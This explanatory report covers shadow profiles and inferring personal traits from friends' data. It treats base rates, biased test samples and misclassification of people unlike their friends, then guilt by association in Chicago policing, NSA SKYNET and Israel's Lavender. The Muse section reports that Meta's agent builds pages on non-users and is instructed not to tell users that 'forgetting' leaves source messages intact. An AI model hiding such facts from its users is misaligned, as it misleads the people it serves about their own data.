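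### Network size and contact lists together

David Garcia, one of the three researchers, returned to Friendster in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* and added a second trait, relationship status. He found robust support for what he calls the shadow profile hypothesis, that data from a service's users predict personal information about people who don't use it. Predictions improved as the network grew and as more users shared their contact lists, and each factor strengthened the other's effect.

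Suppose Tomas has 20 friends. If 30% of them have joined the platform and 30% of those upload their address books, the platform can identify about two of his friends (20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8). If twice as many friends join, it can identify 3.6, and if twice as many of those also upload their address books, it can identify 7.2. This suggests that one friend's decision to upload an address book reveals more about Tomas when many of his other friends have already joined.

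### Twitter users before they joined

Friendster had shut down its network by the time of these studies, and its data did not show who had shared a contact list. In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) tried to overcome both limitations by studying Twitter, which was still running. They picked accounts at random, discarded those that looked like celebrities or spammers, and kept 1,017 users with English-language accounts. They defined a user's friends as everyone that user had mentioned at least four times, which gave them 68,447 friends.

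Each tweet included a record of the app used to post it. The researchers assumed that anyone who had ever tweeted from Twitter's iPhone or Android app had shared a contact list. This group made up more than 78% of the people in their data.

They could locate 630 of the 1,017 users from tweets with map coordinates or from places named in their profiles. For each of these users, they guessed the city where most of the user's friends lived, counting only friends who had joined Twitter earlier and shared their contacts. This is a neighbour vote with cities instead of parties, and it uses only information that Twitter could have had before the user joined.

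The guess named the right city 32% of the time. The median error was 68.7 km, compared with 6,308.9 km for guesses based on the same number of randomly chosen users. Random guessing is a weak comparison because the users were spread over many countries and a randomly chosen user often lived on another continent, so any method that got the country right would have done much better. Methods that use full information are a more useful comparison. Garcia and colleagues report that these typically miss by 28 to 57 km, so friends who had joined earlier were nearly as informative as full information.

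Errors were smaller for people with more friends already on Twitter, but the relationship was weak. In simulations, higher rates of contact sharing gave slightly better guesses.

A harder test was to predict what people would write in their profile biographies. The researchers reduced each biography to two numbers, so that similar texts had similar numbers, and predicted a user's pair by averaging those of the user's friends. Across all users, the predictions were no better than random guessing. They were better only for users with more than the average number of friends who had joined before them. A platform could therefore have estimated where many future users were, but learned little about how they would describe themselves unless they had many friends already on it.

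Garcia and colleagues list several limits to their findings. They inferred friendships from tweets that users wrote after joining Twitter, whereas a platform would have to infer a non-user's friendships from address books. Their sample may not represent the population, so they conclude only that someone can have a shadow profile, not that everyone can. Everyone they studied also eventually joined Twitter. People like Tomas, who never join, may have friends who are less informative, and a researcher could check this only if non-users volunteered accurate information about themselves.

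The researchers used simple averages partly because they believe that developing techniques for inferring facts about non-users raises ethical questions that need answers first. Better methods would probably predict more.

### What friends write and where they go

A friend's profile lists a few fixed facts, but friends also post a steady stream of text. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017, published in a journal in 2019), Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell found that a Twitter user's behaviour is predictable using only what their friends post. Rather than testing one particular program, they estimated how much information the friends' text contains, and therefore how well any method could do.

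*Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* later applied the same kind of measurement to movement, estimating the largest share of a person's movements that any method could predict correctly. On Weeplaces, a location-sharing service, this limit averaged 47% using the person's own past movements, 44% using only their friends' movements, and 40% using the movements of strangers who had visited the same places.

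These limits are upper bounds on accuracy, and an actual program might do much worse. The two figures for other people are also extrapolations from ten friends or ten strangers each. Predicting a person's next word or next café doesn't necessarily reveal a trait such as political party or sexual orientation. The finding about strangers matters little for Tomas, because picking out strangers who visit the same places as him requires knowing where he goes. His friends can be identified from their own phones, so the result for friends matters more to someone who discloses nothing.

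### What companies have done

These studies all show what a company with the right data could do, but not that any company did it. Sarigol and colleagues write that they provide no evidence that shadow profiles exist, and Garcia and colleagues found none on Twitter. Garcia gave the same caution about his 2017 study in Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*.

Companies keep contact details that people's friends supply. According to Garcia's lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, a campaign group called Europe-vs-Facebook filed a complaint about shadow profiles in 2011, and a bug at Facebook exposed private information of six million users in 2013. The information included phone numbers and email addresses that Facebook had gathered from other users' contact lists, and Science News Explores' *Social networks can learn about you through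 your friends* notes that some people had never given Facebook those numbers. Facebook fixed the bug. Sarigol and colleagues report that its officials denied that collecting the data breached privacy, because members had submitted it voluntarily, although the details were their friends' rather than their own.

The bug is good evidence that Facebook held partial shadow profiles in the narrow sense that it had facts about its users that they had withheld and others had supplied. It is not evidence that Facebook inferred anyone's politics or sexual orientation from the people they knew.

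There is less evidence about non-users. Gizmodo quotes a statement by Facebook that it had no shadow profiles, "hidden or otherwise", of people who hadn't signed up. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, told the US Congress that Facebook did collect data on people without accounts, for security purposes, but that he was not familiar with the term "shadow profiles". Both statements could be true, because a company can store a non-user's phone number or log their visits to its pages without assembling the data into anything it would call a profile. Neither statement shows whether Facebook ever used such data to guess non-users' traits.

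In the best-known case of data reaching a company through friends, the British firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on American Facebook users through an app that collected information about the people who installed it and about their friends. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* calculates that the reported 270,000 installations would have exposed about 68 million profiles, or about 250 per installation. Facebook later counted 70.6 million affected Americans. This case did not involve inference either, because the friends had put the information on Facebook themselves, though they had not given it to the app.

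### Meta's Muse

In September 2026 Meta, Facebook's parent company, launched Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users. According to Meta (2026), it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate on a user's behalf, and it asks for approval before steps such as sending an email. To carry out these tasks, it can read a user's inbox and messages, which contain a lot of information about other people.

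TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (6 October 2026) analysed Muse's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser. Every hour, Muse updates pages about its user and the people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who don't use Muse. The pages record how the user met each person, their shared interests and disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in the user's circle. Muse had about four million users at the time, and each of them presumably knows many people who have never used it.

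Meta did not dispute these findings. A spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", and that users control how much access it has and can tell it to forget things. The person described on a page has this control only through the user. TIME also found that asking Muse to forget something does not necessarily erase the message that contained it, and that Muse has instructions not to point this out.

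Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a separate computer in Meta's cloud. Meta says that other users' agents cannot access this machine and that Meta's advertising system does not receive the data. The instructions tell agents to pass on general lessons, such as when reminders work best, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta said these lessons improve the product and do not go directly from one user's machine to another's. It also plans to offer encryption that would prevent Meta from reading the data, but had not done so when TIME published its article. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that Meta can use what people ask its models unless they turn that setting off.

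The privacy group EPIC was more suspicious, writing in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that many people have questioned whether Muse is another way for Meta to gather as much personal data as possible.

Muse's pages on non-users are shadow profiles in the broad sense, since they hold information that others supplied about those people. They differ from the profiles that Garcia and his colleagues simulated. If one of Ana's friends writes in an email that Ana voted for party A, Muse can record it on the friend's page about her. The source would be a statement about Ana or an email she wrote to the friend, not a count of how her friends vote.

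Muse draws inferences about its own users, and its instructions direct it to identify goals that they "have not said out loud". But TIME does not report that it infers the traits of non-users from the people they know or resemble. The system, as Meta describes it, would also make this difficult. If all ten of Ana's friends used Muse, ten separate machines would each hold a page about her, but none would have the data to work out that eight of the ten friends support party A.

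## What an accuracy figure says about one person

If a platform flags Ana as having some sensitive trait, we can't work out how likely the flag is to be right without the trait's base rate, even if the predictor did well in tests.

Consider 100,000 people and a predictor that flags 80% of those with a trait and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | 2% have the trait | 50% have the trait |
|---|---|---|
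| People with the trait | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Correct flags | 1,600 | 40,000 |
| Wrong flags | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| All flags | 11,400 | 45,000 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 14% | 89% |

If a classifier flags 80% of people who have a trait and 10% of people who don't, and 2% of people have the trait, about six in seven flagged people don't have it. This is because 10% of the 98% without the trait is more people than 80% of the 2% with it. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a person has the trait by 0.8/0.1, or 8, so odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49 (14%), and even odds become 8 to 1 (89%).

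The flag still carries information in the rare case, since it raises a person's chance of having the trait from 2% to 14%.

Real base rates vary about as widely as those in the table. *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (2016) reports base rates for several traits in a sample of Facebook users. The last column shows the precision the same predictor would have for each trait.

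| Trait | Share of sample with it | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness score of 5 or more | 1.4% | 10% |
| IQ below 90 | 7.3% | 39% |
| IQ of 130 or more | 13.0% | 54% |
| Drinks alcohol | 48.5% | 88% |
| Democrat | 59.6% | 92% |

The 54% precision in the IQ row also depends on a sample with an unusually large share of high scorers. IQ tests are designed so that only about 2% of people score 130 or more. In the general population, the predictor's precision would be about 16%, even if it worked exactly as well.

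### Why a high AUC doesn't help

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the predictor in the example has an AUC of about 0.93. Kosinski and colleagues reported the same AUC for telling men from women by their Facebook Likes.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the trait gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so it doesn't depend on how common the trait is. In a population of 100,000 where 2% have the trait, 2,000 people have it and 98,000 don't. If the AUC is 0.93, each person without the trait has, on average, a 7% chance of scoring higher than a person with it. An average person with the trait therefore ranks below nearly 6,900 people without it, more than three times the number of people who have the trait.

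If the platform raised its cut-off so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of people without the trait, it would catch about 42% of those with it, assuming the same bell curves. Precision would rise to 46%, so more than half of its flags would still be wrong.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its scores match how often people have the trait. For example, 80% of the people it gives an 80% chance have the trait. A calibrated score already takes the base rate into account. When 2% of people have the trait, a calibrated version of the predictor would give each flagged person a 14% chance and everyone else about 0.5%.

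Calibration isn't enough. A predictor that gave all 100,000 people a 2% chance would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5. A predictor can also lose its calibration when it moves to a new population. If a platform calibrated its scores on a population where half had the trait, it would tell flagged people there was an 89% chance they had it. If it then used those scores in a population where only 2% had the trait, 14% of the people it flagged would have it.

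Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B judge whether the writers of online posts leaned Republican or Democratic and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. When GPT-4o's confidence was lowest, its F1 score was around 0.5, which is what guessing would achieve. When its confidence was highest, the score was above 0.8.

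A platform could therefore act only on the confident guesses. It would still need to check how often such guesses are right about people like Ana, because a confidence of 5 is not a probability.

### People who withhold a trait for a reason

Tests that hide known labels at random leave out the people who chose to stay silent. One user may leave the politics box blank because she finds forms tedious, and another because her boss can see her profile. Altenburger and Ugander say it is typical to assume instead that people reveal information "completely at random", so that the chance of disclosing a trait doesn't depend on anything else about the person.

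Suppose 1,000 users of Ana's platform are split evenly between two parties, but party B is unfashionable there, so only 40% of its supporters list their party, compared with 80% of party A's. Then 400 users list party A and 200 list party B, so party A seems to have two-thirds of the support. Of the 400 who list nothing, 100 support party A and 300 support party B. A predictor trained and tested on the 600 who list a party would start from the wrong base rate for the other 400.

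Ana's silence is also evidence. Counting her ten friends as only two independent votes gave an 84% probability that she supports party A, or odds of 5.4 to 1. Supporters of party B are three times as likely to stay silent (60% against 20%), so her silence lowers the odds to 1.8 to 1 and the probability to 64%. If party A were the unfashionable one and the percentages were reversed, her silence would raise the probability to 94%.

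The platform can't work out this correction from its own records, because it would need to know the party of people who haven't told it. A separate survey might supply the answer, if people who hide their politics from a platform will tell a pollster.

### Test users who are easy to classify

Many studies of political prediction on Twitter tested their programs on politicians and people who had announced their party. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, asked how well such a program would do on ordinary users. Ruths had a stake in the answer because he had co-written one of the earlier studies.

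The researchers collected three groups of American users. The first was 397 governors, senators and representatives, and the second was 1,837 people whose profiles stated their politics. The third was meant to be typical, so the researchers began with 10,000 users whose profiles mentioned no party. Five paid workers looked at up to ten politically relevant tweets from each user who had written any, and the researchers kept a user if at least three workers agreed on a party. Only about 3% of the 10,000 met this standard.

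They then trained and tested the same type of program on each group separately. It relied mostly on the words and hashtags that people used.

| Group | Accuracy | Always guessing the more common party |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 91% | 51% |
| People who state their politics | 84% | 53% |
| Ordinary users who mention politics | 68% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the sizes of the groups. For ordinary users, the program was only eight percentage points more accurate than calling everyone a Democrat. Even these users were easier to classify than average, since they had said enough about politics for strangers to agree on their party. Ana, who has said nothing, would have been among the 97% whom the researchers left out.

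A program trained on one group also did badly on the others, with accuracies between 54% and 72%. Only 9% of the words and other features that best indicated party were common to both politicians and ordinary users.

Cohen and Ruths also write that a program trained on politicians was right about only 11% of ordinary users. Later work has repeated this figure, but it is almost certainly a mistake. The lowest accuracy in Cohen and Ruths's results is 54%, and with only two parties to choose from, reversing the answers of a program that was right 11% of the time would make it right 89% of the time.

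Their result is about words rather than friends, and they suggested that a user's neighbours might help where words don't. But friends' labels barely helped to predict politics in Zheleva and Getoor's college data either.

Newer programs do better with ordinary conversation, but it is still hard to find typical people to test them on. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o on posts that were not about politics. Its F1 score was 0.69 for users of the debating site Debate.org and 0.80 for users of Reddit. It did well with posts about religion and economics, and worse with sports, music and fashion. The Debate.org users had all stated a party, and the Reddit users had all been active in a partisan community. Lee and colleagues warn that these people were more willing than average to signal their politics.

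Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, avoided some of this problem by using 1,384 people who had given researchers their Twitter usernames, age, gender, class and politics in a 2018 survey. They gave the usernames to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that could look up the accounts on the web. The models got politics wrong most often. For that trait, they had to choose between strongly liberal, strongly conservative and a middle group for everyone else, and o3 was right at most about half the time. Always choosing the middle group might well have been more accurate.

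Both models are now old, and current ones may do better. The experiment also showed that such models answer even with little evidence. In a separate test with invented accounts, the models guessed the traits of users whom X, formerly Twitter, had suspended, though only a name and a picture were still visible.

### Labels that are themselves doubtful

An accuracy figure measures how well predictions match labels, and the labels may be wrong. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, reviewed 327 studies that predicted 14 traits from people's online activity. Gender appeared in 241 of them, political orientation in 33 and sexual orientation in only 7. The reviewers found that reliable labels were often hard to get. They cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of Twitter users state their political affiliation, and a study in which 34% of users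 gave no location and others entered answers such as "Justin Bieber's heart".

Wrong labels can make a predictor look worse than it is. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, a predictor that classifies 80% of people correctly will seem to classify only 74% correctly, because the wrong labels contradict many of its correct answers and agree with a few of its mistakes.

Labels can also make a predictor look more accurate than it is. Cohen and Ruths had workers guess people's politics from their tweets, then trained a program to match those guesses using tweets by the same people. An ordinary user whose tweets misrepresented her politics could have misled both the workers and the program. Lee and colleagues labeled Reddit users' politics according to the community where other members approved of their comments, though they removed those comments before testing. When five people classified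 users from samples of their comments, the majority agreed with the label 92% of the time.

Coarse labels also hide errors. Most of the political studies that Hinds and Joinson reviewed sorted people into two, three or four groups. One study asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal, and accuracy in predicting their answers was between 22% and 27%. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

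Hinds and Joinson also complain that many studies report accuracy without recall or a full table of right and wrong answers. To apply a result to a particular person, a reader may need to calculate precision at a new base rate, which requires knowing what share of people with the trait the program catches and what share of people without it the program wrongly flags. A single accuracy figure can also hide that a program misses nearly everyone with a rare trait, as happened with lesbian users of Friendster.

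Their review can't show how good these studies were. They found no accepted way to judge the quality of machine-learning research, so they rated each study by the ranking of the journal or conference that published it.

### People whose ties cross groups

A predictor that relies on friends makes most of its errors on people who differ from their friends. People come to differ from their friends in many ordinary ways. Someone may be the only supporter of party B in a family that has voted for party A for generations. A journalist who covers an extremist movement has its members' numbers in her phone. A social worker knows many people with addictions, and nearly all of a recent religious convert's friends may belong to their old religion.

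A predictor's overall accuracy can hide poor results for people whose ties lead outside their group. *Towards Unbiased Federated Graph Learning* (2025) points out that good results for members of a large group who mostly know each other can mask these poor results.

The gap can be very large, at least in networks of documents. In *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) tested programs that guess a scientific paper's subject from its text and the papers linked to it by citation. In one network, 14% of papers had fewer than a quarter of their links to papers on the same subject, and in the other, 18% did. A standard graph neural network was 37 percentage points less accurate on these papers than on the whole test set in one network, and 52 points less in the other.

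Some of these papers were hard to classify, since a program that ignored the links also did worse on them, by 21 and 27 points. But that program had the best F1 score on them of the seven that Ness and colleagues tested, so using the links made the predictions for these papers worse overall. It is unknown whether the gap is as large for people, since friendships may reveal more or less than citations do.

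Loveland, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, show mathematically how this can happen. They analyse a simple network that adds a person's own data to her friends' data and has learned from people who match a share *h* of their friends. Take somebody with *d* friends who matches a share *h* + α of them. With two parties, the network gives her these scores:

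right party: 1 + *b*α  
wrong party: −*b*α  
where *b* = *d* / (1 + *d*(2*h* − 1))

For a typical person, α is 0, so the right party scores 1 and the wrong party 0. If people usually match 70% of their friends but one person matches only two of her ten, then her α is −0.5 and *b* is 2, so the right party scores 0 and the wrong party 1. Her network favours the wrong party by as much as a typical person's network favours the right one.

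Loveland and colleagues conclude that anyone whose ties differ from most ties in the network is at risk of being misclassified, including people whose friends are like them in a network where most ties connect unlike people. Ness and colleagues found no clear evidence that this last group is at risk, and their results fit equally well with the simpler view that people unlike their friends are harder to classify in any network.

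### Why collecting more friends doesn't cure this

Knowing more of a person's friends reduces errors that come from chance. Suppose Lena shares her party with 60% of the people she might befriend. If the platform knows one randomly chosen friend, that friend's party matches hers 60% of the time. If it knows 101 such friends, the majority's party matches hers about 98% of the time.

Now suppose Karim shares his party with only 40% of the people he might befriend. The platform guesses his party correctly 40% of the time from one friend, but only about 2% of the time from the majority of 101 friends. The extra friends make the guess more consistent but less accurate.

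The formula from Loveland and colleagues implies the same thing. If a person has ten friends, the network in the example predicts her party correctly when more than 45% of them share it. If she has 100 friends, more than 49.5% must share it, because her own data counts for less.

More friends also make a platform's estimates overconfident. In the earlier example of a trait that 5% of users have, a person whose ten friends included two with the trait had a 21% chance of having it too. A social worker might have the same proportion, with ten clients who have the trait among her 50 contacts. The same calculation gives her a 99.5% chance, because it treats each client as separate evidence that she has the trait, when her job explains all ten.

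More labels don't help either if friends are no more alike than two people picked at random. *Towards Quantifying Sampling Bias in Network Inference* (2018) compared several ways of choosing whose labels a program could see. In networks where ties were unrelated to the trait, neither the choice of people nor the number of labels made a difference.

Information about each connection can help. The platform could ignore the social worker's ten contacts if it knew they were clients, and it could give more weight to the convert's recent friends if it knew when the convert had met each one. Loveland and colleagues found that neural networks which keep a person's own data separate from her friends' tend to treat unusual people better, but this doesn't help Ana, who has given the platform almost no data of her own.

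People who differ from their friends may also be more likely to keep quiet. The lone supporter of party B has a good reason to hide it from a family that supports party A. If so, a predictor would do worse on silent users than on the users in its tests, but none of these studies measured how common this is.

For example, suppose a platform's predictor gives each of 1,000 users who have disclosed their party an 80% chance of supporting party A. Of these, 900 have typical friendships, and 85% of them support party A. The other 100 have ties that cross party lines, and only 35% of them support it. In total, 800 support party A, so the predictor looks perfectly calibrated. If people with cross-party ties make up 40% of the silent users with the same score, instead of 10%, a silent user with that score has only a 65% chance of supporting party A.

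Ness and colleagues tried to correct such errors by retraining their networks to give more weight to the groups on which they did badly. This often recovered much of the lost accuracy, though it usually lowered accuracy somewhat for the other groups. But to sort the papers into groups, the researchers had to use the true labels, including the ones the network was supposed to predict. Ana's platform can't do the same, because it would need to know her party already to tell whether she is unlike her friends.

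## Guilt by association: when a tie becomes a ground for suspicion

So far, a platform has only guessed Ana's party, perhaps wrongly. Suppose vandals now wreck the party B office in her town. The platform predicts that Ana supports party A, because eight of her ten friends do. The police think a supporter of party A probably did it, so they add her to a list of people to question. A court then makes her pay for the damage, because she was on the list and can't prove where she was that night.

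Suspicion requires stronger evidence from the same eight labels than prediction does, and blame requires stronger evidence still. A prediction can be useful if it is right more often than chance. Suspicion means that someone treats Ana differently, by watching, stopping or questioning her, and it can harm her even if nobody accuses her of anything. Blame means holding her responsible for the damage. Even a correct guess about her politics would be very weak evidence that she wrecked the office, since hardly any supporters of party A wreck offices.

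Guilt by association is treating a person as suspect or blameworthy because of the people they are tied to or resemble. The phrase is nearly always used as a criticism. But it isn't always wrong to consider a person's ties. The police, for example, have good reasons to talk to a suspect's friends, who may be witnesses or accomplices. The hard question is how much suspicion or blame a tie can justify by itself.

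### Personal guilt in American law

In 1954 the FBI arrested Junius Scales, who had led the Communist Party in North and South Carolina. A jury convicted him under the Smith Act, which made it a felony to be a knowing member of an organisation that advocated overthrowing the US government by force. When his appeal reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Scales v. United States* (1961), Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that in American law "guilt is personal". The state may punish someone for his relationship to other people's crimes only if that relationship is substantial enough to make him guilty himself.

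The justices therefore read the Act as covering only active members who knew of the organisation's illegal aims and intended to bring them about by violence. On that reading, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act did not impute guilt to anyone merely for his "associations and sympathies". The Court still upheld Scales's conviction by five votes to four. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Scales v. United States*, he served 15 months of a six-year sentence before President Kennedy commuted it.

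On the same day, in *Noto v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of another Communist. It held that a court must judge a defendant on the evidence in his own trial, not on what people suppose the Communist Party believes. A prosecutor who inferred Ana's conduct from her predicted party would make much the same mistake.

Harlan also warned against reading too much into the principle, because the law of conspiracy already makes some relationships criminal. But a conspirator's tie to the others counts against him because he formed it by agreeing with them to commit a crime, and that agreement is part of the offence.

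*Healy v. James* (1972) concerned a milder penalty. Students at a state college in Connecticut wanted to set up a chapter of Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing group some of whose chapters had been involved in campus violence. The college's president refused to recognise the chapter, partly because he doubted it would be independent of the national organisation. The Supreme Court held that guilt by association alone was not enough to deny the students their rights. The college had to show that the students knew of the organisation's unlawful aims and specifically intended to further them.

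These two cases are about punishment and the loss of rights. *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979) deals more directly with suspicion. Police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin also searched the customers, and the Court held that merely being near a suspect does not give police probable cause to search a person. None of these decisions deals much with watching a person or keeping her name on a list, which is what most systems that use ties are for.

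### Chicago's list of likely victims

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department tried out a list of people at high risk of gun violence, the Strategic Subject List. The first version predicted who would die by homicide, using only people's ties to past victims. For each person with an arrest record, the program counted the homicide victims who had been arrested with him and those who had been arrested with one of his fellow arrestees. It looked back five years and gave more weight to recent links.

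Department staff reviewed the scores, made some changes and sent 426 names to the city's district commanders. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by the research organisation RAND, followed these people, and everyone else with an arrest record, for the next year.

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
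| Not on the list, but linked to an earlier victim | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Arrest record, but no link to a victim | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |

Another 85 victims had no arrest record, which brings the total to 405. The ties did help predict who would die, since people with a link died at about 12 times the rate of people who had an arrest record but no link. Yet only 3 of the 426 people on the list became homicide victims that year, and the other 402 victims were not on it. Homicide is so rare that a person's risk can rise greatly and still be small.

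Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on the list with people who had similar records and ties but were not on it, and found no significant difference in how many became victims of shootings or homicides. People on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but that estimate is uncertain because it is based on nine arrests among them and five in the matched group.

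The police department explained to the researchers that officers searched the list for possible suspects after a shooting, so a prediction that someone was in danger became a reason to suspect them. Saunders and colleagues thought these searches might have helped to solve some cases, and they found no convincing evidence that the list had caused any shootings. But the program had picked people because their associates had died, and it did not distinguish between those likely to be shot and those likely to shoot someone. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and in many districts officers approached people on the list when they noticed them.

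A person could also do very little about his score. It could rise because a man he had once been arrested with was murdered, even if the two had not spoken for years.

By the fifth version, the developers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had dropped co-arrests and relied on people's own histories, such as their age at their latest arrest, their arrests for weapons and violence, and the number of times they had been shot or assaulted. They reported that 29% of the 400 people who scored highest on an improved model were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If so, the predictions had become much better, though most of these people were still not involved.

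The scores did not become a more careful basis for suspicion. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the department had scored everyone arrested in a four-year period, almost 400,000 people by July 2018, including people arrested for minor offences and people with no history of violence. Gunshot victims whom police had never arrested had no score. Arrests counted even if a court had acquitted the person or prosecutors had dropped the charges.

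Confirmed gang members made up 16.3% of the people scored by the fifth version, but one district commander told the inspectors that he thought about 95% were gang members or associates. An intelligence officer believed that all of them were gang members. Neither the score nor any tie had shown either claim to be true. Officers began putting the scores in arrest reports in 2015, and the sheriff's office and sometimes prosecutors received them too. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* adds that police used the scores to choose people for targeted arrests, and that the list included people never charged with a violent crime or illegal gun possession.

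The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019. Chicago's experience suggests that removing ties from a predictor does not prevent guilt by association if officers still treat everyone with a score as a member of the same group.

### A journalist who resembled a courier

Ahmad Zaidan came under suspicion partly because he resembled people the US government was looking for. He was Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief and had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once. His name appears in *SKYNET* (2012), a set of US National Security Agency slides that Edward Snowden leaked. The slides describe an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders by comparing phone records, without following calls from known suspects.

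The analysts had seven phone identities belonging to known couriers and records of about 55 million phones in Pakistan. They hid one courier at a time, trained a program to tell the others from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and checked whether it could find the hidden one. When they set the cut-off so that the program missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of other phones. Adding phones mentioned in intelligence reports about couriers reduced this to 0.008%.

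Among 55 million phones, a rate of 0.18% means 99,000 false alarms, and 0.008% means 4,400. Suppose, generously, that 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers. The better program would find 500 of them along with 4,400 others, so only about one flagged phone in ten would belong to a courier. The analysts also assumed that every randomly chosen phone belonged to an innocent person. Their estimate that the program would find half the couriers was very rough, because they had only seven to test it on.

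They were also encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one in a random 500. This shows that the program could pick out phones that interested the agency, but not that the agency's interest was justified. Zaidan's case illustrates the difference. His phone probably had the highest score among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slide about him gives his employer and also labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood.

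Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group, according to The Intercept (2015), which published the slides. The slide included a terrorism watch-list number, so the government had apparently suspected him before the program scored him, and the NSA would not explain why. The program therefore probably did not create the suspicion, but it may have seemed to confirm it. A reporter who travels to meet militants would have phone records like a courier's whether or not he was one. In his letters, Bin Laden treats Zaidan as a journalist and discusses how much influence to seek over Zaidan's documentary.

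In his denial, Zaidan wrote that it was absurd to infer a journalist's affiliation from "their contact book, phone call logs, or sources". The Committee to Protect Journalists, in *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015), warned that treating such contacts as evidence of terrorism could discourage reporting in a country where journalists routinely interview the Taliban.

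The slides do not show that anyone was attacked or arrested because of a SKYNET score. The Intercept notes that other leaked documents show the United States choosing drone targets partly from phone data, and it quotes Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, saying in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". How much any one score counted in such decisions is not public.

### Lavender

Abraham (2024) reports in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli army used a program of that name to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers said the army relied on the program almost completely early in the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people. They put its error rate at about 10% and said it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militants, or none.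 One said he typically spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

The army rejects this account. In *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), it says that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army may attack, and says its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

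Human Rights Watch (2024) found some evidence that is hard to reconcile with the denial. In a presentation in February 2023, an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Because the presentation came before October 2023, it can't show how officers used the tool after that. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully check the reported claims without access to the army's systems.

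Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rehak, a computer scientist, say in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) that Lavender gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely their data resemble those of a few confirmed militants, and that the army sets a threshold for targets. They say, based on journalists' investigations, that the data include family relations and social structures.

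Human Rights Watch points to a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, that describes a machine similar to Lavender. The traits that could raise suspicion include a person's social connections and sharing a chat group with a suspected militant. It is unknown whether Lavender uses these traits. Fortune (2024) mentions reports that Lavender was trained partly on data from civil defence workers. If so, an ordinary civilian could score highly by resembling other civilians.

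Associations have a different role in war than in criminal law. The army correctly replies that a member of an organised armed group can be a lawful target without a court first finding him guilty. Membership is the legal test, so the important question is whether a particular man is a member. Human Rights Watch objects that the laws of war presume people to be civilians, whereas an army that relies on a score built from connections and resemblance starts to presume the opposite. In a place as crowded as Gaza, a chat group might include a militant's neighbours, cousins and customers.

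If the officers' 10% is the share of marked people who were not militants, Lavender was more precise than most predictors of human traits, but it would still have marked about 3,700 people wrongly. A person killed by mistake has no chance to explain himself, as he could if the police questioned him. The officers told Abraham that the army usually bombed its targets at home with their families present.

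The claims about human review may also be compatible. An army can require independent checks while its officers spend 20 seconds on each. Ben Daniel, a fierce critic of the war, argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, their approval shows very little about who is being killed or why. The officers' accounts support him on this narrow point. A reviewer who checks only a target's sex will not catch any errors about the target's associates.

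### Judging a post by its author's company

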